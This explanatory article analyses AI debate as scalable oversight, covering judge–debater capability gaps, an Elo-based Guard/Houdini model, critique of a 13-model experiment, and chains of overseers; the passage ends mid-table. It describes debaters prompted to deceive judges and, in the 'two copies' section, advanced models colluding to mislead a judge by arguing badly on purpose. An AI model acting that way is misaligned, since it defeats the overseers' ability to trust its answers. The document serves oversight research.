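# How the success of AI oversight depends on the capability gap between judge and debaters

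## Judges, debaters and what a capability gap is

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, reads the arguments and decides which answer to accept. Debate is one of a family of methods called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) uses that term for supervision (labels, rewards or critiques) that stays reliable even after models have broadly reached human level.

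The need for better oversight comes from the way companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good from bad. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A rater who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is right, and so cannot reward models for being right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes how models then learn to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

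### One question, three procedures

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether she can leave her flat early without paying a penalty. The lease is forty pages long, and the correct answer is no.

In direct answering, she decides without help from a stronger model. If she knows nothing about leases, she can only guess, and over many such questions she would be right about 50% of the time, the chance level for any question with two possible answers.

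In consultancy, one model argues to the judge for one answer and nobody opposes it. Suppose the model has to argue that a tenant can leave. It quotes clause 12, which lets a tenant leave on two months' notice. When the judge asks whether there are exceptions, it talks about how common such clauses are. It never mentions clause 31, which suspends clause 12 during the first year, and she has no reason to ask about it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate, and gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, where the model misleads and the rater cannot tell. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, though an ordinary chatbot does not argue for the wrong answer half the time.

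In debate, a second model argues no, and it has an incentive to quote clause 31. The first replies that clause 31 covers only business tenants. The second quotes the definitions on page one, where "tenant" means anyone who signs. At that point the tenant only has to read one sentence rather than understand the whole lease.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this game in *AI safety via debate*. The debaters compete for the judge's verdict, and only one can win. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can settle whether that holds in a given setting. If it does, a debater who expects an able opponent does best by telling the truth. They compare the judge to a novice watching two very strong Go players. The novice cannot assess individual moves, but can let them finish the game and count the score.

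The comparison works only if the two players are about equally strong, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Experimenters therefore usually have two copies of the same model debate, and the capability gap is then between that model and the judge. They also tend to assign the debaters opposite answers, whereas Irving and colleagues let both choose freely, even if they chose the same answer.

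### Standing in for systems that do not exist yet

To measure how often a judge is right, an experimenter needs to know the right answers, but this research concerns systems whose answers nobody can check. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues turned into an experiment. The experimenter picks a task that the model does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results only at the end. In Bowman and colleagues' example, people with no medical training want sound medical advice from a model that has memorised a lot of research, along with a lot of debunked research and social media posts. They may not ask a doctor or look anything up. In practice, most experimenters use questions with known answers instead of experts.

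The design fails if the non-experts don't need the model. Bowman and colleagues had two groups of five people and excluded one participant from each. Working alone, each of these two had scored far above the rest of their group and above the model, so there was no capability gap to study with them as overseers.

People are also slow and expensive, so many experimenters have a weaker model judge stronger ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and they acknowledge that the weaker model is an imperfect stand-in for a human judge. They suspect that training has prepared models much more for answering questions directly than for judging arguments. If so, a model could score poorly as a judge because the task is unfamiliar. They also call it a key uncertainty whether people could follow a superhuman system's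 arguments at all.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

There are two ways to make debaters stronger than a judge. In the tenant's case, one is to give the models the lease and keep it from her, which creates an information gap. The other is to give her all forty pages as well and rely on her being unable to work out how the clauses fit together, which creates a reasoning gap.

The early experiments used information gaps, mostly out of necessity. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had no debaters that could outthink a person, so they gave the debaters more information than the judge. In a small demonstration, two programs saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels that the programs revealed. Michael and colleagues used text instead. Their debaters had read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, and the judge saw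 only the arguments and short quotations from the story. General knowledge doesn't help with the plot of an obscure story, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story and describes its judges as lacking the text but "otherwise as capable" as the debaters.

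Experimenters now have several ways of making the other kind of gap:

- Kenton and colleagues gave judge and debaters the same questions in mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden, and used a weaker model as the judge.
- Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did likewise with programming problems and visual puzzles, where the judge sees both the problem and the proposed solution.
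- Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, weakened a judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and holding its visible reply to under fifty words.
- Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave the debaters a calculator and the judge none.

These gaps are not interchangeable. A judge without a calculator may still reason well, and a judge that cannot write out its reasoning still has all its knowledge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, preferred debaters that beat the judges on general benchmarks, because such a gap covers many abilities, including persuasion. This makes it harder to tell which ability makes the difference. Their human judges had no expertise in the subjects under debate,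 such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets, so they were probably short of both facts and practice in reasoning about them.

Good results with an information gap may not carry over to a reasoning gap. One reason is that a debate about a hidden text gives the judge pieces of that text. Michael and colleagues note that if their debates had continued indefinitely, the debaters could have revealed the entire story and closed the gap. Elasky and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the advantage of debate weakened once the judge could see the passage, and infer that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence and not from better checking. A reasoning gap does not shrink in this way, because the tenant can see every clause and still be no nearer to an answer.

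The hidden-text experiments also depend on software that compares each quotation with the story and marks it as genuine if it matches. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence of this sort, since otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could make up a rival story and the judge couldn't tell. No comparable tool marks a step of reasoning as valid. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters would have to narrow their disagreement to a single inference so simple that the judge could check it without knowing what most of the words mean. This is a lot to ask, and Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about it.

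A judge who can see everything often scores well above chance without a debate, so a debate has less room to improve the judge's accuracy. A small gain in that setting is therefore weak evidence that debate would not help a judge who is missing a crucial fact.

### The gap or the judge

Suppose some test gives every judge and debater a capability score in points. Two judges and two sets of debaters then make four pairings:

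| | Weak debaters (30 points) | Strong debaters (50 points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak judge (10 points)** | Gap of 20 | Gap of 40 |
| **Strong judge (30 points)** | Gap of 0 | Gap of 20 |

Raising both the judge and the debaters by 20 points moves us from the top left to the bottom right but keeps the gap at 20. If only the gap matters, the strong judge facing strong debaters is right exactly as often as the weak judge facing weak ones. If the judge's own level matters, the two success rates differ.

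Much of the available evidence fits both possibilities. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one, while keeping the same debaters, raises the judge's level and also narrows the gap, so either change could explain a better result. Strengthening the debaters while keeping the same judge is more informative, because it changes the gap but not the judge's level.

The success of oversight might depend on the size of the capability gap, or only on whether the judge is good enough. A liar's chances plausibly depend on how much cleverer the liar is than the listener, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) accordingly models oversight as a game between players of unequal capability. Irving and colleagues had a theoretical reason to think otherwise. They replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time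 grows only moderately with the size of the question. Working alone on proposed answers, such an algorithm can settle questions in the class NP, roughly those whose answers are quick to check. With perfect debaters, it can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory however long the computation takes, which most computer scientists believe to be far larger. The judge gets the right answer even though the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. They conclude from it that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' own capability becomes the practical limit, so the size of the gap matters little, but that nobody knows whether people are above that threshold.

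Whether two gaps along the diagonal are the same depends on the scale used to measure them. A 20-point gap at the bottom of a test may be a larger or smaller difference in capability than a 20-point gap at the top. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, are attractive partly because a given difference always predicts the same rate of wins. The questions also have to stay the same. A strong judge may know more of the answers, and would then do better in the bottom row even if the debaters said nothing useful.

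### Final accuracy and lift

Because of that last difficulty, researchers score judges in two ways. Final accuracy is the share of questions the judge ends up answering correctly, and the natural comparison is with the chance level of 50%. Lift is the judge's score under debate minus the same judge's score under a baseline, usually direct answering or consultancy. Carro and colleagues measure lift by asking each judge the question before and after the debate.

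Three invented judges show how far the two scores can part ways:

| Invented judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate | Lift over direct answering | Lift over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 55% | 68% | 18 points | 13 points |
| Middling | 72% | 60% | 72% | 0 points | 12 points |
| Strong | 88% | 80% | 91% | 3 points | 11 points |

The weak judge gains six times as much over direct answering as the strong judge does, but it still gets about one question in three wrong. That is too many to trust it to decide which of a powerful system's claims to accept. The strong judge could have gained at most 12 points, however good the debates were. So lift is the right measure of what debate contributes, but final accuracy matters to anyone relying on the verdict.

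The choice of baseline matters just as much. Compared with consultancy, debate appears to help all three judges about equally, including the middling one, who would have done exactly as well alone. Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also object to direct answering as a baseline, at least when there is a hidden text, because the judge then has less information without the debate than with it.

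Final accuracy can also make an oversight procedure look better than it is. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a procedure in which the model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are right so often on many questions that this judge would score very well without providing any oversight. They prefer to compare how well a model does with the judge when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one. If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the difference in natural logarithms is about 0.29 in favour of honesty, whereas the difference is zero for a judge who always believes the model.

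## A rating model for judges and debaters

To tell whether the success of oversight depends on the capability gap between judge and debaters or on the judge's own capability, we need a formula that allows for either. Engels and colleagues built one from Elo ratings.

They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep a system in check, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis, and the Guard wins when the judge accepts the right answer. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, then:

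chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions, chosen so that every 400 points of advantage multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. Players with equal ratings each win 50% of the time, a player 200 points ahead wins 76%, and a player 400 points ahead wins 91%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives another way to read the formula. Each player has a strength, its chance of winning is its share of the two players' combined strength, and its Elo rating is that strength on a logarithmic scale. A judge of strength 10 facing debaters of strength 1 therefore wins ten times out of eleven, or 91% of the time, the same as a player 400 points ahead.

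To find the domain ratings, Engels and colleagues have every model play Guard against every model playing Houdini, and record how often each Guard wins. They then choose the ratings that best reproduce those results. Each model gets two domain ratings, one for each role, because a model that argues well may still judge badly. Each model's general rating is its score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on which of two models' replies people prefer.

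### A curve with two plateaus

Domain ratings describe models that have already played. To predict how a future model would do, Engels and colleagues need a rule that turns a general rating into a domain rating. They propose a curve with three parts:

- Up to some general rating g1, the domain rating stays at a low plateau, because the model cannot play the game at all. Their example is a toddler at chess.
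- Between g1 and g2 it rises in a straight line. A slope of 1 means that 100 extra points of general rating bring 100 extra points in the game, and a slope of 0.5 means they bring 50.
- Above g2 it stays at a high plateau, because nobody can play the game any better. Two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses would always draw.

They call this curve a Double ReLU because it is the difference between two ReLU functions. A ReLU is zero up to a certain point and then rises in a straight line.

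They tested the curve on a simple game called Counting-to-21. Two players take turns counting upwards from 1, each saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who stops at 16 can always win, because the opponent must then stop somewhere from 17 to 20, and 21 is within reach from all of those. For the same reason, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning places to stop. The first player can therefore always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21.

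Engels and colleagues explained the rules to a range of language models, asked each to write a program that plays the game, and had the programs play each other. As predicted, the ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose for mid-strength models, and levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy. In their summary of the work, they add that strong models had consistently higher ratings in one of the two roles, which they attribute to the first player's advantage.

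This is decent evidence that such curves exist, but the game is an easy case. Its perfect strategy fits into a few lines of code, so the curve had to have a top plateau and a capable model was bound to reach it. Nobody knows a perfect strategy for judging debates. Some weaker models also strayed from the curve, and Engels and colleagues suspect that Chatbot Arena measures how much people like a model's replies as well as how intelligent it is.

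### When only the gap matters

Between the plateaus, both roles follow straight lines. Suppose the judge has a general rating of g and the debaters are D points above it, at g + D. Let mG be the judge's slope and mH the debaters' slope. Let aG and aH be the intercepts, which are the domain ratings that the two lines give at a general rating of zero. Then:

judge's domain rating = aG + mG × g

debaters' domain rating = aH + mH × (g + D)

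Subtracting the second from the first gives the judge's advantage in the game:

advantage = (aG − aH) + (mG − mH) × g − mH × D

Dividing the advantage by 400 gives the base-10 logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. So the judge's level affects success only through the term (mG − mH) × g, and the gap only through the term −mH × D.

If the slopes are equal, the term with g disappears and only the gap matters. Judge and debaters can then improve by the same amount indefinitely without changing how often the judge is right. If the debaters' slope is zero, the term with D disappears and only the judge's level matters. The judge would do equally well whether the debaters were 200 or 2,000 points ahead. If the judge's slope is zero, only −mH × (g + D) remains, so success depends only on how good the debaters are, and improving the judge doesn't help.

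The table works out some cases with both intercepts at zero:

| Judge's slope | Debaters' slope | Judge at 0, gap of 200 | Judge at 1,000, gap of 200 | Judge at 1,000, gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 36% | 91% | 85% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 24% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

With equal slopes of 1, a judge facing a 200-point gap in general rating is right 24% of the time at every level. If the judge's slope is 1 and the debaters' is 0.5, a judge facing the same gap is right 36% of the time at a general rating of 0 and 91% of the time at 1,000. Accuracy is higher at 1,000 because the judge's domain rating is also 1,000, while the debaters, with a general rating of 1,200, have a domain rating of only 600. The bottom row reverses the slopes, and the judge's accuracy at a constant gap then falls sharply as everyone improves.

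The intercepts also matter, because they represent how much the game favours one side at the start. A 400-point head start for the judge would raise the 24% in the top row to 76%. That figure would still be the same at every level, because a head start does not change which of the two quantities matters.

The plateaus complicate this because the slope there is zero. If debaters reached a point where they could not argue any better, a wider gap would no longer hurt the judge. A judge on the low plateau would gain nothing from a small improvement, though a large one might move it onto the slope. The outcome of the same game can therefore depend on the gap over one range of capability and on the judge's level over another.

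Summaries of this work tend to mention only the capability gap. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites it for the finding that oversight success falls as the gap grows, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as a study of success "as a function of the capability gap". That description is reasonable if the judge stays the same and stronger models make stronger debaters, but in general it omits half of the formula. It fits debate especially poorly because Engels and colleagues found that the debater slope in that game was close to zero.

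### Can one number describe a model?

The formula needs a single number for general capability. Such a number can predict much only if models' strengths are related, and scores on different benchmarks do tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which one underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the share at 79% for a set of frontier models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. These shares come from different statistical methods, so the differences between them don't mean much.

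There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar one-number model to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, though they state that one number cannot really capture what a model can do. Their one-number model predicted most scores well, but several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

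For oversight, the more serious worry is that these benchmarks mostly test whether a model can solve problems by itself. If judging is as unfamiliar to models as Kenton and colleagues suspect, a judge's domain rating could lag behind its general rating. If a company trained a model specifically to judge or to persuade, the model's domain rating would also change while its general rating stayed about the same, and the curve would no longer describe it.

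### Straight lines and ratings that add up

Engels and colleagues say that they chose straight lines for simplicity and that the true relationship between general and domain ratings may not be linear. For each game, they decide whether to include a plateau using a standard statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

The models Engels and colleagues list have general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. By the Elo formula, people should prefer the strongest model to the weakest about 83% of the time. Many curves look straight over a range this short, but they extend their lines to gaps of around 1,000 points. Their data would not show a plateau or bend beyond the tested range, so their estimates for large gaps are much less secure than those for small ones.

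The Elo formula assumes that advantages add up. If A is 100 points better than B, and B is 100 points better than C, then A must be 200 points better than C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) examines this assumption in detail. Rock, paper, scissors violates it, since each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that such cycles also appear in records of human chess, the game Elo designed the system for.

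Bertrand and colleagues show that ratings can mislead even when there are no cycles. If one player narrowly beats everybody, and another narrowly loses to that player but easily beats everyone else, Elo can give the second player the higher rating and so predict the wrong winner when the two meet.

Something similar could happen with judges. Here are two invented ones:

| Invented judge | Right against weak debaters | Right against strong debaters | Average |
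|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |

Judge B might rely on spotting clumsy mistakes, which strong debaters don't make, and so do worse than judge A against them. Because B is right more often overall, B still gets the higher rating, and the formula wrongly predicts that B will also do better against strong debaters. Anyone who used these ratings to pick a judge for a very capable system would pick the wrong one. The remedy is to look at the individual pairings as well as the ratings, to see whether the higher-rated judges keep their lead as the debaters get stronger.

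### The judge who guesses

The Elo formula also doesn't account for guessing. A judge who ignores the debate and tosses a coin between two answers is right 50% of the time, however skilled the debaters are. But the formula's predicted success rate falls towards zero as the debaters' advantage grows, to 9% for a judge 400 points behind and about 0.3% for a judge 1,000 points behind.

For some kinds of oversight, zero is a sensible lower limit on the success rate, as with a guard dog that sleeps through every burglary. In a debate over two answers, a judge would have to be wrong every time to reach zero, and confusion alone wouldn't cause that. The debater with the false answer would have to win consistently, even against an equally able opponent defending the true one. This can happen to some extent, for example when the false answer is a popular misconception, so a judge can score below 50%.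 But a judge who knew this was happening could do better by guessing.

Researchers who study perception have a standard way to handle guessing. Suppose a volunteer has to say which of two sounds contained a faint tone. Even when the tone is inaudible, the volunteer will be right half the time. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the usual formula, in which the success rate starts at the guessing rate and an S-shaped curve covers only the remaining distance to 100%. If we ignore occasional slips of attention and use the Elo formula as the S-shaped curve, we get:

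chance that the judge is right = 0.5 + 0.5 × (chance from the Elo formula)

The right-hand column below is only an illustration of what such a floor would do, and not a fit to anyone's data:

| Judge's advantage in domain rating | Elo formula | With a 50% floor |
|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1% | 50.5% |
| −400 | 9% | 55% |
| −200 | 24% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 200 | 76% | 88% |
| 400 | 91% | 95% |

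The floor doesn't change the earlier algebra, because success still depends on the same advantage. If the slopes are equal, only the gap matters, and if the debater slope is zero, only the judge's level matters. But changes in the success rate are half as large. With a judge slope of 1, a debater slope of 0.5 and a gap of 200, raising the judge's level from 0 to 1,000 now increases its success rate from 68% to 95%, compared with 36% to 91% under the plain formula.

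Published ratings come from fitting the plain formula, so they can't be used to look up the new success rates in the table. Under the plain formula, a judge who is right 50% of the time is evenly matched with the debaters. With a floor, that judge is far weaker than the debaters, and an even match corresponds to a score of 75%. Ho and colleagues also simplify their model by leaving out the floor. Their curve runs from 0% to 100%, although they note that a model guessing among four options would score 25%.

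The floor could also change the fitted slopes. Suppose that stronger debaters push a weak judge's accuracy down from 55% to 51%. Under the plain Elo formula, this drop means the debaters gained only 28 points on the judge, so the debater slope looks nearly flat. With a 50% floor, the same drop means they gained 294 points. A flat debater slope is therefore much better evidence that the gap doesn't matter when the judges score well above chance, because accuracy near 50% has little room to fall.

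## Rating many judges against many debaters

An experimenter has to vary judges and debaters independently to separate the effect of the judge's level from that of the capability gap. Engels and colleagues did this with 13 language models in work presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Every model judged debates between two copies of each model, including itself, for a total of 169 judge-debater pairings. They note that earlier experiments had covered only a few models.

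The weakest of the 13 models was Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B, with a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,103. The strongest was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 1,377. Ten of the 13 came from Google or Meta.

Each debate had three rounds. A debater called Alice spoke first, one called Bob defended the opposite answer, and each could read everything the other had said so far. The judge then read the transcript and picked a winner. Engels and colleagues told debaters and judges alike to think before responding, and borrowed their prompts from Kenton and colleagues. They took 20 questions from each of four existing collections:

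- TruthfulQA has general-knowledge questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception.
- QuALITY has questions about long texts, including stories like the ones in Michael and colleagues' debates.
- PrOntoQA has artificial logic puzzles, where the answer follows from a list of stated rules.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer.

For QuALITY and BoolQ, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The other two collections have no text to hide.

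### From verdicts to ratings

Engels and colleagues fitted the 13 judge ratings and 13 debater ratings to all the results together. They measured fit with cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. If a judge was right in 15 of 20 debates against one debater, the best prediction for that pairing is 75%, which the Elo formula gives when the judge is rated 191 points higher. But the judge's rating also has to fit its results against the other 12 debaters, so the final rating is a compromise.

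They estimated the margin of error by bootstrapping, repeating the fit 200 times on random resamples of the results and checking how much the ratings changed. Finally, they plotted each model's two domain ratings against its Arena rating and fitted the lines described in the previous section.

### Better judges, unchanged debaters

On TruthfulQA, the judges' ratings rose with general rating, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly constant. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and, with more noise, on PrOntoQA. So on these three datasets, a judge's success depended on its own general rating and hardly at all on how far ahead the debaters were. On BoolQ, both judge and debater ratings were mostly flat, so a judge's success depended on neither its general rating nor the debaters' lead.

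Engels and colleagues call this promising. They infer that a model specialised in oversight might remain effective even against extremely persuasive debaters.

Stronger judges may do better on TruthfulQA simply because they know more of the answers. If every judge ignored the debate and answered from memory, the judges' line would still rise and the debaters' line would still be flat. The ratings can't rule this out because they are based on final accuracy, not on how much the debate improved it. QuALITY is a better test because a judge who has not read the text has to rely on the arguments. The rising line there is the experiment's best evidence that more capable models are better at judging, at least when there is an information gap.

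Engels and colleagues also ran three other oversight games. Which role gained more from general capability depended on the game:

| Game | Guard's rating | Houdini's rating | Role that gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rose | Roughly flat | Guard |
| Mafia | Rose | Rose | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rose | Houdini |
| Wargames | Rose | Mostly flat | Guard |

The paper describes the Houdini line in Wargames as mostly constant, while their April 2025 summary has both roles improving, with the Guard improving faster. They advise anyone designing an oversight game to look for one that favours the Guard from the start, with a steep slope for the Guard and a shallow one for the Houdini. Debate has the right slopes, but a flat Houdini line there doesn't mean what it would in the other games, because the same model argues both sides of a debate.

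### What two copies can and cannot show

Two copies of the same model argue against each other in these debates, so every verdict is a win for one copy and a loss for the other. Since a wrong verdict counts as a Houdini win, the debater's rating measures how often these debates mislead the judge rather than how persuasive the model is.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) distinguishes persuasiveness from judge accuracy. It defines persuasiveness as how often one debater beats a different one after both have argued each side, and judge accuracy as how often the judge is right when the two debaters are identical. Engels and colleagues measured only judge accuracy.

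Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose a strong debater is 300 Elo points more persuasive than a weak one, and having the truth on its side is worth 150 points to either of them. The judge is then right this often:

| | Weak liar | Strong liar |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak honest debater** | 70% | 30% |
| **Strong honest debater** | 93% | 70% |

An experiment in which two copies of the same model debate each other covers only the two cells that contain 70%. Its debater line would be flat even if the strong model were 3,000 points more persuasive, because the extra skill helps both sides equally. The experiment provides no evidence about the dangerous case, the 30% cell, in which a strong liar faces a weak honest opponent.

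The flat line could also mean that the stronger models were no more persuasive than the weaker ones. Engels and colleagues say in their summary that debaters "stagnate", but this shouldn't be read as a limit on persuasion, because Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which persuasiveness rose with size and capability across the Claude models. If the same was true of these 13 models, the gains more likely cancelled out.

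They need not cancel exactly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended a position they already held. A model that knows more will believe the right answer more often, so the honest copy should have an advantage that grows with capability. When the model believes the misconception, the copy arguing for it should have the advantage instead. However, in side-by-side comparisons from the same experiments, arguments that went against a model's beliefs were rated higher for quality. The experiments used subjective questions with no agreed answer, so they cannot show how often a judge would be wrong.

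If the honest copy's advantage did grow, the debater line would slope downwards and judges would do better with stronger debaters, which is what supporters of debate hope for. Some of the fitted slopes across the four games were slightly negative, but Engels and colleagues regard these as flat lines with some noise and set them to zero in their later calculations.

Speaking order is another complication. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found a significant bias towards the second speaker when debaters take turns, as Alice and Bob did. If Bob has the right answer half the time, this bias helps the judge on some questions and hurts on others, pulling overall accuracy towards 50%, which would hide some of the difference between good and bad debaters.

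Engels and colleagues acknowledge a more basic assumption, that both debaters try to win. Two advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. If both wanted the judge to accept the same false answer, the one assigned the truth could argue badly on purpose. The judge would then hear a strong case for the false answer and a weak case for the true one, even though the debaters were equally capable.

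### Few wide gaps

Most of the experiment's 169 pairings do not resemble a weak judge overseeing a much stronger system. The judge has a lower Arena rating than the debaters in only 78 pairings. The debaters lead by 200 points or more in only six, all with one of the three smallest Llama models as judge.

Stronger debaters can't measurably lower the accuracy of a judge who is already close to guessing by much. The colour scale on Engels and colleagues' chart of debate pairings runs from about 40% to about 90%, so some judges were at or below chance and others were well above it. The judges furthest above chance were probably the strong ones, and they rarely faced much stronger debaters. The flat line is therefore good evidence about capable judges and debaters of similar strength, but weaker evidence about wide gaps.

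### Few questions

Twenty questions is also a small sample. A judge whose long-run accuracy is 75% will often score anywhere from 55% to 90% on 20 questions. Pooling results over 13 debaters helps, but every pairing uses the same 20 questions, so an unusual set would affect them all.

An experiment of this size could easily miss a small upward slope for debaters, yet such a slope could determine whether a judge can oversee a much stronger model. Suppose the true slope were 0.2. Across the tested range of 274 points, debaters would gain about 55 points in the game, and a judge who was right 75% of the time against the weakest debater would be right 69% of the time against the strongest. By a rough calculation, this effect is near the limit of what the experiment could detect. Over a range of 1,000 points, the same slope would lower the judge's accuracy from 75% to 49%.

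### Untrained debaters and older models

Engels and colleagues prompted their models to deceive rather than training them to. They say that training would have been more realistic, but that the companies that own many of the models do not allow it. They accept that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do.

A debater trained against a judge can learn that judge's particular weaknesses, which a prompted debater has had no chance to do. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which trained debaters against a judge, a weakened judge held up much worse than the standard one. New experiments are needed before assuming that the flat line also holds for trained debaters.

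The 13 models are now far behind the best available. This matters less for the judges' line, since there is no obvious reason for better models to stop improving as judges just above 1,377. It matters more for the debaters, because there may be a level of skill at which a debater can construct a false argument that even an equally able opponent can't refute in three rounds, and possibly none of these models has reached it.

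### Arena ratings as the yardstick

Arena ratings measure general capability imperfectly, and errors of this kind tend to flatten a fitted line. If you plotted people's weight against their height after adding a random error to every height, taller people would still be heavier on average, but the line would be less steep. This could explain some of the flatness in the debaters' line, but not all of it, because the judges' line uses the same Arena ratings and still rises. The contrast between the two roles is therefore more trustworthy than the exact slope of either line.

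Elasky and colleagues (2026) tested five programming and puzzle pairings, and their results give another reason to doubt a single yardstick. They cite Engels and colleagues as background but use a different design, in which one model proposes a solution and an equally strong critic can agree or disagree. They scored judges on macro-F1, which weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings and made no difference in the other two.

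Debate helped in the pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The gap in problem-solving ability did not explain which pairings benefited. Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of the programming problems by itself and its judge solved 52%, but debate added nothing. The gap was narrower for Qwen3.5-122B, which solved 74% to its judge's 65%, yet debate added 7 or 14 points, depending on the prompt.

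This supports Engels and colleagues' decision to rate each model separately in each role, but it also suggests that a general rating is a poor guide to ability in either role. The result is compatible with the flat debater line, even though the critic's ability made a difference here, because a critic who can side with the truth adds information, whereas in a debate between two copies one of them always has to argue against the truth. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a law, and that their pairings don't fully separate the critic's advantage over the judge from broader differences in capability.

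## Chains of overseers

If a capability gap is too wide for one judge, a chain of overseers might be able to cross it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the system people want to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and other researchers call it bootstrapping. It is appealing because no overseer has to judge a system far above its own level.

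A chain of overseers replaces one wide capability gap with several narrow ones, so it can help only if the size of the gap affects how well oversight works.

### Every step has to succeed

Engels and colleagues divide the general gap between the first overseer and the target system into n equal steps. With a gap of 500 and two steps, an overseer rated 1,000 oversees a system rated 1,250, which then oversees one rated 1,500. They treat each step as a separate game, take the overseer's chance of winning it from the Elo formula, and multiply the chances together:

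chance that the chain succeeds = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Adding steps makes each one easier, because the system being overseen is closer to its overseer, but it also adds another chance to fail.

In one of their examples, both slopes are 1, the general gap is 500 and the domain gap is 300. The domain gap is the target's rating as a Houdini minus the first overseer's rating as a Guard. It is 200 points smaller than the general gap, which means the game favours the overseer. If a Guard and a Houdini had the same general rating, the Guard would be 200 points ahead in the game. The overseer's lead in each step is therefore 200 − 500/n, and the formula gives these results:

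| Steps | General gap in each step | Overseer's lead in the game | Chance for each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | −300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | −50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | 33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | 75 | 61% | 14% |

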